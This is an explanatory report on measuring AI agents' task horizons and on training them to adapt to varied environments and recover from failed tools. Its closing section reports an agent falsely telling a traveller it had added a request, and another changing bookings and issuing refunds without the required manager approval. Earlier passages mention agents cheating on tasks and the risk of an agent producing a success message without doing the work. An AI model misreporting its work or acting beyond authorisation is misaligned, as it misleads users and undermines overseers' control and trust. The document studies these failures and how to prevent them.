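In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, so its newer figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 above. The larger set soon reached its limits too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks were that long.

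METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says the update added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, he reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He also writes that no model met the standard on tasks that call for judgement.

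The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

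These horizons also come from unusually tidy tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It tries to find and rescore attempts in which an agent cheated. It also compares agents with people new to the task, who take longer than an employee who knows the project.

Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own") reports OpenAI's published data on its own researchers' use of coding agents. The agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. With a single half-life, doubling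 the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46 per cent would become 21 per cent. The smaller drop, to 35 per cent, again suggests that the tasks differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent.

The breakdown by type of work supports this. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 29 per cent of those that involved building an environment for training or testing models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

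Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work, citing OpenAI data in which the internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. The gap between tidy and messy tasks is real, but the slow growth is harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If researchers give better agents harder work, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

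## Training in varied worlds so that the agent learns to adapt

The right way around an obstacle may differ from one company's network to the next. Suppose the software agent trains in many simulated companies. In half of them, a failed download works on the second attempt. In the other half, the package server never comes back, but there is a copy of the library on the disk. An agent that only retries, or only searches the disk, succeeds in half of the companies. An agent that retries once and then searches the disk succeeds in all of them.

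If every training company had been of the first kind, always retrying would have earned as much reward as the more flexible policy. When no single response works in every world, an agent earns more by treating its first failure as evidence about which world it is in. Domain randomisation, environment design, meta-learning and Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP all rely on this idea. These approaches differ mainly in how they choose the training worlds and in what the agent can remember.

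### Why the agent needs a memory

The agent can switch from retrying to searching only if it remembers that the retry failed. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Suppose two worlds require different actions at the same place and for the same goal, and the agent isn't told which world it is in. If its memory is the same in both, it will choose the same action in both, which will be wrong in one of them.

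Let ρ be the probability that a good policy reaches the place, and let g be how much worse a wrong action is there than a right one. Let ε be the most that the agent loses, in either world, compared with the best policy for that world. Ignoring discounting, the agent chooses wrongly in at most a share ε/(ρg) of its visits. The contents of its memory in the two worlds must then differ by at least

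1 − 2ε/(ρg)

on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). If the agent always reaches the place, a wrong choice costs 1 point, and the agent loses at most 0.1, the difference is at least 0.8.

Richens and Everitt's theorems assume that someone tells the agent what has changed. This theorem doesn't, so it better fits an agent that sees only a timeout. But it compares the agent with the best policy for each world, which in effect already knows which world it is in. If the agent reaches the place before it has any evidence of which world this is, no agent could match that policy, and the theorem doesn't apply.

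This happens in the game that Yamin and colleagues built to test the theorem. A corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down, and in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent knows which end it should reach, but it can't tell from the corridor whether the controls are swapped. It has to try a move at the fork, see which way it goes, and turn back if necessary.

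An agent without memory reached the right end in only 19 per cent of episodes. It would have reached it in 50 per cent by always pressing the same button, but it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. An agent that could see its last three steps succeeded in 88 per cent. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past from step to step, succeeded in 75 to 78 per cent. A recurrent agent that was told about the controls also succeeded in only 78 per cent, so the other recurrent agents probably fell short because such networks are hard to train, not because they failed to identify the world.

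The researchers also tried to infer the state of the controls from each agent's internal activity. On the first visit to the fork, their guesses were no better than chance. On later visits, they were right at least 97 per cent of the time for the agents with memory, but still only half the time for the agent without it.

### Widening the range of worlds

Domain randomisation is the simplest way to supply varied worlds. Designers choose a range for each feature of a simulator, such as friction or weight, and draw new values for every episode. Ranges that are too narrow may not include the real world's values, but if the ranges are very wide from the start, the agent may succeed too rarely to learn.

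*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) automated this choice. The OpenAI team trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. An ordinary program calculated which faces of the cube to turn, so the neural network only had to carry out the turns without dropping the cube. This was still hard because nobody could accurately simulate how the parts of the cube rub and catch on one another.

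In *automatic domain randomisation*, every range starts as a single value, based on measurements of the real robot. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It picks one feature, sets it to the top or bottom of its current range, and draws the other features at random from theirs.
2. It runs the policy and records how many goals the hand achieves.
3. When it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed amount. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end back in.

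By the end of training, gravity in the simulator varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth. The cube's width varied from 49 to 66 millimetres.

The team measured the effect on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to as many as 50 orientations in a row. They trained two policies with the same settings for just under 14 days each. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real robot, while the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the robot. With longer training on more computers, the automatic method reached 32 on the robot. Each robot figure comes from only ten trials, but the differences are large. The comparison somewhat favors the automatic method because the robot had changed since the team tuned the hand-chosen ranges, though avoiding such retuning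 is one of the method's main advantages.

Widening the ranges gradually also made training faster. When the team instead trained new policies on fixed ranges, learning took longer the wider the ranges were.

The team trained its best Rubik's Cube policy for several months, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. To test it, they had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one. The full sequence had 43 operations: 26 face turns and 17 turns of the whole cube. Using a cube with built-in sensors, the hand completed at least half of the sequence in six trials out of ten and all of it in two. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. Even a 20 per cent success rate on the full sequence implies fairly reliable handling, because finishing 43 independent operations that often requires succeeding at each one about 96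 per cent of the time.

The team also disturbed the hand in ways not included in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still turn several faces in each case. The team didn't measure how much worse the hand did, so this is evidence that it tolerated the disturbances but not that it handled them well. A glove mainly changes friction and finger shape, so it may not differ much from what the simulator had already varied.

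### What the hand learned while it was working

OpenAI tested in simulation whether the robot's policy, which used a recurrent network, was learning about its surroundings as it worked. The hand took about 5.6 seconds for its first turn of the cube and eventually about 4 seconds per turn. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through, the time jumped and then fell again. When they suddenly changed the simulator's physics, the hand also became more likely to fail for a while, presumably because it was still acting in ways that suited the old physics.

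They also disabled a joint at random partway through the task. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, so the hand was adapting to the broken joint. But it never did quite as well as a hand whose joint had been broken from the beginning. The researchers suggest that the network may have had trouble revising what it had learned about the intact hand, or may have had less time to learn about the broken joint. The first problem would be a serious weakness for an agent on a long task, because hours of normal operation could make it slower to notice a change.

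A second network predicted from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, and was right more than 80 per cent of the time. For the cube's weight, it was right only 50 to 60 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that weight matters less for turning the faces, in which case remembering it would have helped the policy little. They also noticed that the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on a difficult turn for a while. They suspect that while the cube was hardly moving, the policy lost what it had learned about how the cube behaves when it is turned over.

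### Building worlds that are hard but possible

Random variation rarely produces structured worlds. For example, blocks scattered at random over a grid hardly ever form corridors, so an agent trained among them meets few dead ends. *Unsupervised environment design* tries to address this by having a program choose training worlds that suit the agent's current ability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomisation as the special case in which the program gives every possible world the same score and so chooses among them at random.

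Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED, which trains three networks together. The *adversary* builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and the walls. The *protagonist*, which is the agent that the designers want to train, tries to solve the maze. The *antagonist* is a second agent that tries to solve the same maze. The protagonist's regret is estimated as

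regret ≈ U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

where U is the reward that each agent earns. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. The antagonist's score stands in for the best possible score, which is seldom known.

Suppose an agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, with less for taking longer. If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents score 0, so the regret is 0. If it builds an empty room, both may score 0.95, and the regret is again 0. In a maze with a short detour, the antagonist may score 0.9 while the protagonist fails, for a regret of 0.9. In a longer maze that the protagonist also fails, the antagonist may score only 0.6, for a regret of 0.6. The adversary therefore gains most by building the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist can solve it, the adversary has to build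 a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes they had not seen before. On one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts. Agents whose adversary only tried to make them score badly succeeded in 10 per cent, and agents trained on randomly placed blocks never succeeded. On a harder maze, the figures were 18, 0 and 0 per cent. PAIRED's success rates are low, but its adversary was given no description of a maze.

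In another experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When the researchers stopped limiting how hard it could push, an adversary trained to lower the robot's score made the task impossible, and the robot earned no reward for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

If training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy, the protagonist's policy minimises its largest possible regret. Dennis and colleagues also prove that such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that success and failure are clearly separated and that some policy can do this. But three networks that learn against one another may never reach an equilibrium. A weak antagonist can also fail in a solvable maze, and PAIRED then treats that maze as impossible.

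Later methods drop the antagonist. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) generates levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each one, and stores those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels, not on its first attempt at a new one, because learning from random levels would pull it away from the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) also makes small edits to the stored levels and can run on a single desktop graphics card.

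These methods depend on good estimates of regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. They propose an estimate that identifies such levels more reliably, and a level generator that gets more frequent feedback while it builds a level.

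Even when the adversary knows the exact regret, it can choose companies that teach the agent nothing. Suppose the agent sees the same timeout in two simulated companies. The outage is accidental in one and deliberate in the other, each calls for a different response, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. An agent that guesses will be right half the time, so its regret is 0.5 in each company, and training can't reduce both at once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this *irreducible regret*. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) shows that it can halt learning. If regret is lower everywhere else, the adversary keeps choosing these two companies, and the agent stops improving in companies where it could still learn.

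*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes an alternative score called *learnability*. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is

p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half of the time, 0.05 when it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. It favours the same tasks that are most useful for GRPO, in which some attempts succeed and others fail. It also doesn't require anyone to know the best possible score. But an agent that guesses in the two ambiguous companies succeeds half of the time, so they have the highest possible learnability even though the agent has nothing left to learn there. The designers can solve this problem only by changing the companies, for example by adding a notice the agent can read or an engineer it can ask.

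### Preparing for the worst

An older approach, *robust reinforcement learning*, trains an agent to do as well as possible in the worst world that it might face. The designers specify, for each state and action, a set 𝒫 of possible probabilities for what happens next. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019), the agent then learns the value of each action from the target

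r + γ min over p in 𝒫 of E[Q(s′, a′)]

The symbols mean the same as in Q-learning, and a′ is the next action. The agent assumes that the worst outcome the designers allowed for will happen next.

There is a good argument for this. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that a policy that is best in the expected world can do about as badly in another possible world as a policy chosen arbitrarily. But training for the worst case also makes an agent cautious, as a simple choice shows. Suppose the software agent can either try a detour or stop and report the problem, with these rewards:

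| | Ordinary network | Network where the detour does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Try the detour | 1 | −0.2 |
| Stop and report | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the two networks are equally likely, the detour earns 0.4 on average and is the better choice. An agent that prepares for the worst compares the lowest reward from the detour, −0.2, with the 0.1 from stopping, and stops. It would stop even if the chance of meeting the harmful network were one in a million, because its rule ignores probabilities. An agent that minimises its largest regret, and must choose one action or the other, takes the detour because that gives up at most 0.3, while stopping could give up 0.9. Dennis and colleagues trace these three rules to decision theory, where Laplace, Wald and Savage proposed them for choices in which the probabilities are unknown.

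Caution is sometimes right. If the agent could lose 20 points by taking the detour, instead of 0.2, it should stop under all three rules. The worst-case rule is flawed because it makes the agent stop in both cases.

The effect grows with the length of a plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each succeeds between 90 and 99 per cent of the time. An agent that assumes the lowest rate at every step estimates the plan's chance of success at 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, although the true figure could be as high as 0.90. It will therefore tend to avoid long detours. Because the set of possibilities depends only on the current state and action, the agent still assumes the lowest rate for its next attempt after a hundred successful retries. An agent that learns which world it is in can instead be careful at first and become bolder as the evidence comes in.

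Designers can reduce the caution by allowing for fewer possibilities. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the main difficulty is choosing a set of possibilities that keeps the problem solvable without making the agent too conservative. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) says that planning for the worst transitions leads to "very pessimistic policies", and it considers the worst case only for the reward, when the agent isn't sure what its designers want. In its example, the agent must choose between two routes without knowing which of two reward functions is the true one. The top route could earn as little as 70, while the bottom route earns at least 90 under either function, so the agent can prepare for the worst and still act by taking the bottom route.

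### Learning to learn within a single attempt

OpenAI's robot hand learned to adapt as a by-product of training in varied worlds, whereas *meta-learning* makes adaptation the goal of training. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), an agent plays several episodes in a randomly chosen world before moving to another. Its recurrent network keeps its memory between episodes and loses it only when the world changes. At every step the network receives its previous action, the reward, and a signal for whether the episode has ended. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over all the episodes in a world.

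The agent therefore learns slowly through its weights, which change over many worlds, and quickly through its memory, which changes at every step. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that exploration needs no separate reward, because an agent that explores quickly in the first episode earns more reward in the later ones.

Duan and colleagues first tested this on slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. With five machines and ten pulls, the agent won 6.7 times on average, compared with 5.0 for random choices and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians designed for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the agent won 439 times, compared with 464 for the Gittins index. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index, so the network was capable of a better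 strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

They then trained an agent to find a target in small mazes, which it saw in first person, with two episodes in each maze. In new mazes of the same size, its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. In larger mazes than it had trained on, the average fell from 180 steps to 152. The agent had evidently learned to use what it found out in the first episode, but it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. When they gave it five episodes instead of two, its routes became slightly longer after the second, so it had not learned to keep improving.

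*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by a team at DeepMind, applied this method on a far larger scale. The team's agent, AdA, acts in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has its own rules about what happens when objects come close together. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube may turn into a purple cube. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment, and the wrong combination can destroy an object it needs.

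An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA's memory doesn't. In training, AdA had between one and six attempts at each task. The team then tested it on 1,000 new tasks without changing its weights. It did better with more attempts on over 80 per cent of them, and it kept improving with up to 13 attempts. In one task, it spent its first attempts trying different pairs of objects, found a combination that worked, and then used it more efficiently. After eight attempts, it scored nearly as well as a copy trained further on the test tasks.

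The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with people. Both improved with practice, and AdA improved at least as quickly on most tasks. Comparing their scores is less reliable because the people complained of a delay in the controls. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in AdA's training world. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they were new variants rather than new kinds of problem. The tool task was closer to a new kind, and AdA's ability to learn from its attempts didn't help there.

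An agent trained on tasks drawn at random did much worse than one whose tasks were chosen for their difficulty, and choosing them by estimated regret worked best, especially when the agent had many attempts. A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. Ordinary recurrent networks like those in *RL²* failed to adapt in this world, but networks that could retrieve individual moments from their past succeeded. Most language models also use their context this way, which gives some reason to expect that they could learn to adapt in the same way.

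### Environments for language-model agents

AI companies are now trying something similar by training language models in thousands of different environments. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, supporters of this approach hope that a model will then learn whatever a job requires from its context, as AdA learned the rules of each task from its memory. A new employee may need six months to become useful, and supporters suggest that a large enough context could hold six months of experience.

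Writing so many environments by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have models do it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, presents this work as a continuation of PAIRED. In OMNI-EPIC, one of the systems it describes, a model writes the code for a new environment and for determining when a task is over. A second model keeps only tasks that are new and that the agent could learn from. Another system, ZeroGUI, generates tasks based on what is on a computer program's screen and judges from screenshots whether the agent succeeded. A third, Environment Tuning, changes the environment to give the agent corrective feedback and introduces harder tasks as the agent progresses.

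Such systems can produce far more environments than people can, but they also produce the rewards. If a model that judges screenshots accepts a confirmation message as proof that the task is done, the agent may learn to produce the message without doing the task. PAIRED didn't have this problem, because a program could always detect whether an agent had reached the end of a maze.

How well an agent learns to adapt also depends less on the number of environments than on whether they call for different responses and let the agent find out which one is needed. If a thousand simulated companies all have servers that recover after a minute, an agent can succeed in all of them by retrying, and it will learn no more about telling outages apart than it would in a single company.

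It is still unclear whether this training carries over to unfamiliar environments. Xi and colleagues found little transfer when they trained small models in one environment at a time, and better overall results when they used several. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether companies would get a fully general intelligence by raising their spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion.

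ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests adaptation more directly. Its games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 per cent.

A model's score on such games also depends on the *harness*, the program that connects the model to the game. If the harness records the rules the model has discovered, the model may finish a game in which it would otherwise have lost track of them. A fair comparison between models therefore requires using the same harness.

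Even with the same harness, higher scores alone wouldn't show whether models had become better at exploring any unfamiliar environment or had trained on many similar games. In the second case, the benchmark's games would be new variants of familiar ones, as most of the test tasks were for AdA.

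## Training language-model agents to recover from errors and failed tools

Recovery from a failure takes four steps, and the software agent can go wrong at any of them when the package server is offline:

1. *Detect.* The agent has to notice that the installation failed. A timeout message makes this easy. Noticing is much harder if another server delivers an old version of the library and the command reports success.
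2. *Diagnose.* It has to understand the cause well enough to choose a response. A server that is restarting, a server that has closed for good and a mistyped address all call for different ones.
3. *Repair.* It has to get the library some other way and clean up after the first attempt, for instance by deleting a half-installed copy.
4. *Resume.* It has to go back to the program and check that it no longer crashes. An agent that installs the library and stops there has dealt with the outage but not with the task.

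Partial recovery from errors seems to help agents little. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that completely recovered finished more tasks, but those that only partially recovered finished about as many as those that didn't recover at all.

Small models rarely recover without special training. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had another model check the work of Qwen3-8B on customer-service and other tool-use tasks. About 84 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts contained an error, and it later corrected only 19 per cent of the faulty steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning helps somewhat. Zhu and colleagues collected 191 unfinished attempts that contained a failed tool call, then had a base model and a version trained this way each take the next action. The base model corrected the call 27.2 per cent of the time and the trained version 41.4 per cent.

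### How far agents fall when tools fail

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a test called ToolMaze to measure how well agents recover from failures outside themselves. Its 400 tasks require a series of simulated tools, such as a weather service, a currency converter and a flight-booking system. Some versions of the tasks include tool failures. An *explicit* failure returns an error message, while an *implicit* one returns a result that has the right form but is wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock. If the failure affects only the first call, the agent can get past it by trying again. If it is permanent, the agent has to use a different tool or, if there is none, end the task properly.

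The researchers ran each model with a standard prompt and with one that warned about tool failures. These are the percentages of tasks that three of the nine models completed:

| Model | No failure | Error message, first call | Error message, permanent | Wrong result, first call | Wrong result, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
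| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, warned | 55.5 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Without the warning, Sonnet lost 28 points to errors that a second attempt would have fixed. With it, Sonnet lost almost nothing, so it was able to retry. Wrong results did far more damage because the models accepted them and continued. With the warning, Gemini completed six times as many of the tasks with a temporary wrong result, so it could recognise many of these failures but seldom checked for them unprompted. The warning didn't help MiniMax on these tasks, and it may not have been able to recognise the failures at all. Recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success did, so using larger models didn't help much.

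Agents that operate a computer through its screen show a similar gap between what they can do and what they do unprompted. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen recovered much more often when the instructions told them to. EvoCUA, a model with extensive further training for computer use, rarely recovered even with those instructions. The paper suggests that training on records that show only steady progress toward completion may weaken a model's ability to recover. That would fit what we know about imitation, but EvoCUA also differs from the general models in other ways.

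Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game disrupts the agent's observations and moves rather than its tools. The agent could misread up to a fifth of the squares in view, and up to a tenth of its moves could fail. The rules also changed periodically. The stronger models did most of their looking around in the first few steps and then mostly moved, even though conditions kept changing. An agent that checks its surroundings only at the start will be slow to detect later problems.

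Tool failures lower agents' success rates on many kinds of task. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added failures to existing benchmarks, giving each ordinary tool call a 40 per cent chance of going wrong until the episode reached a set limit. Across seven models and ten groups of tasks, success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. GLM-4.7, for example, fell from 89.5 to 68.4 per cent on telephone-support tasks. Most real tools fail far less often, so these results show how agents perform under stress rather than in ordinary use.

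### Training with unreliable tools

Designers can make tools fail during training so that agents learn to recover. But they can't simply add failures to some attempts and train as before, because GRPO would compare those attempts with ones in which everything worked.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) compare disturbed attempts only with one another. Suppose half of the attempts at a task are undisturbed and succeed 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are disturbed and succeed 30 per cent of the time. If training pools them, the mean success rate is 60 per cent, and a disturbed attempt gets an advantage of +0.82 if it succeeds and −1.22 if it fails. Training then discourages disturbed attempts on average, merely because they were harder. With separate groups, the advantages are +1.53 and −0.65, which average to zero across the disturbed attempts.

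NoisyAgent is a training method that disturbs both the simulated user and the tools. The user may be vague, change their mind or add irrelevant details. Tools may return errors, cut results short, give misleading information or bury the answer in unnecessary text. Training starts without disturbances. Whenever the success rates of disturbed and undisturbed attempts are within 5 percentage points, the program makes that type of disturbance more severe and more frequent, up to half of all attempts.

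Without further training, Qwen3-8B succeeded 14.9 per cent of the time on average across six groups of disturbed tasks. Reinforcement learning without disturbances raised this to 22.1 per cent, and NoisyAgent, which adds disturbances to the same method, raised it to 25.9 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, the three figures were 21.5, 27.5 and 32.1 per cent. Ordinary training therefore produced more than half of the total improvement. Training and testing both disturbed users and tools, so the extra gain of 4 or 5 points mostly shows that the agents got better at handling new examples of the kinds of disturbance they had trained on. Agents trained with NoisyAgent also did better on undisturbed benchmarks, which suggests that they learned something more general than how to handle those disturbances.

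In *AgentRobustBench* (first titled *When Simulation Lies*), Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing agents on a new kind of failure. They applied domain randomisation to the text an agent reads, altering about 4,000 training examples with typing errors in requests, reworded tool descriptions, near-duplicate tools or misleading labels. They deliberately left out of training any errors that occur while a tool is running, such as timeouts, and tested the agent on those as well.

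The baseline was a 3-billion-parameter model that had received the same reinforcement learning on clean examples. Randomised training recovered about 27 per cent of the accuracy that the baseline lost to runtime errors. It recovered about the same share of the accuracy lost to misleading labels, although the agent had practised with those. Accuracy on clean tasks stayed the same.

This is real transfer to failures that training left out, but the test was easy to pass. The agent's first call returned an error, and the agent earned full credit if it then made a correct call, so the retry script would have passed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to "a more persistent retry policy". One of the errors was a refusal for lack of authorisation, and an agent that learns to retry after such refusals may cause trouble when deployed.

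*Bench2Robust* is designed so that retrying isn't always enough. Each training episode follows one of three scenarios. In the first, the usual tool works after a retry. In the second, it fails for the whole episode, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool. In the third, the equivalent tools fail too, and the agent should stop and pass the problem to a person. If failures came and went at random, an agent that always retried would sometimes succeed by luck, and one that sensibly switched tools might still fail.

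A completed task earns 1 point, minus 0.02 for each step beyond 12, so an agent that needs 20 steps gets 0.84. Four or more identical calls reduce the reward to zero, which discourages endless retries. The agent earns nothing for stopping correctly, because the researchers feared that rewarding this would teach it to give up early. To teach it when to stop, they rely on written instructions and exposure to impossible episodes. Their main test omits such episodes, so the results don't show whether the agent learned this.

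Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on shop-assistant tasks and tested it on 402 others. Training raised its success rate on tests with failures from 20.1 to 26.4 per cent. The rate without failures was 64.3 per cent, so most of the loss caused by failures remained. Training and testing used the same kinds of failure. On other kinds of task, the trained agent gained 2.7 points in airline bookings and 1.5 in a general test of tool use, and its change in telephone support was within the noise.

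Giving the untrained model written help worked better than training it. The help consisted of a list of which tools can replace which, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often agents have recovered from each error. It raised success from 20.1 to 36.9 per cent, and combining it with training raised success to 40.8 per cent. But someone has to write the list of replacement tools for each new field, and it doesn't cover obstacles that nobody foresaw. The estimates improve during the test only because the program receives feedback after each task on whether the agent succeeded.

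### Starting from a mistake

Another approach, similar to DAgger, is to put the agent in the middle of a failing attempt and show it how to recover.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) uses this approach for agents that operate several computer applications. A model writes the recovery using hints about the error, but the training examples leave out the hints, so the trained agent must notice the problem itself. The agent also learned to recover from other agents' mistakes, especially when it took over soon after them. When it took over 20 or more steps later, it made more partial progress than before training but never completed a task, presumably because the error had affected too much of the later work.

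The agent also got better at tasks that started without any error. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 9.2 to 24.5 per cent in the training environment, and from 24.1 to 34.9 per cent on Odysseys, a set of tasks with unfamiliar applications. The Odysseys result is better evidence of transfer than a test in the original applications. Some of the improvement may come from extra practice with computers rather than from learning to recover.

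*ReflectPO* uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to recover from errors. The method compares several attempts at one task to find points where the agent took different actions and got different results. For example, in one attempt the agent searched the disk after the timeout and succeeded, while in another it began rewriting the program and failed. The method restores the failed attempt to a point after the rewriting began, and a stronger model adds a hint about what to reconsider. The agent then continues from there, so it has to deal with the changes it has already made.

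All its new actions receive the credit

A = clip((r_new − r_old) / σ, −1, 1)

where r_old and r_new are the rewards of the original and the resumed attempt. The standard deviation σ puts the credit on the same scale as the rest of the training batch, and "clip" limits it to between −1 and 1. If the original attempt scored 0 and the resumed one scores 1, the recovery gets positive credit. If both fail, it gets none. The update again leaves out the hint, so the agent learns to act that way without one.

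The program also checks for loops, in which the agent repeats the same actions and gets the same results. It lets the agent complete the loop, adds a hint and has it continue from there. This gives the agent practice at abandoning fruitless retries, which it would learn only indirectly from a single score at the end of the attempt.

Li and Cai report that ReflectPO had the best average performance on two tool-use benchmarks, though it didn't score highest in every field. Its hints come from a stronger model, so part of the gain may come from that model's knowledge. The errors in training came from the agent's own attempts at similar tasks, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would handle new kinds of obstacles.

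Learning to recover from one kind of error may not help an agent recover from another. *When to Intervene?* examined agents that recovered twice within a task. When both errors were of the same type, the second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4 per cent of cases, compared with 63.5 per cent for all pairs of recoveries. The paper found little evidence that recovering from one type of error helped with a different type. It measured only what agents learn during one task, and long training on many types of error might help more.

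### Rewarding the result that the agent leaves behind

An agent has little reason to learn to recover from a failed tool if it can earn the reward just by reporting success.

Microsoft's *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) checks the records an agent leaves behind and ignores what the agent says. The paper describes an agent that told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, although the field in the booking was still empty. Another agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, changed a hotel booking in 15 of 20 attempts without the manager's approval that company policy required. It refunded money and marked the request as solved.

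The researchers trained this model for 50 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward based on the final records. Afterwards it left the booking and the payments alone in all 20 attempts. The number of tasks it completed correctly in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 out of 507, so it still failed at least once on nearly four fifths of them. The standard is demanding, since an agent needs a success rate of about 97 per cent on a task to have an even chance of passing 20 times in a row.

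The training tasks were not part of the benchmark, so the model hadn't memorised the answers. But the test used the same kind of records and the same check as training. The check measured only whether the agent reached the right final result, not how it got there or whether it could work around a broken tool.

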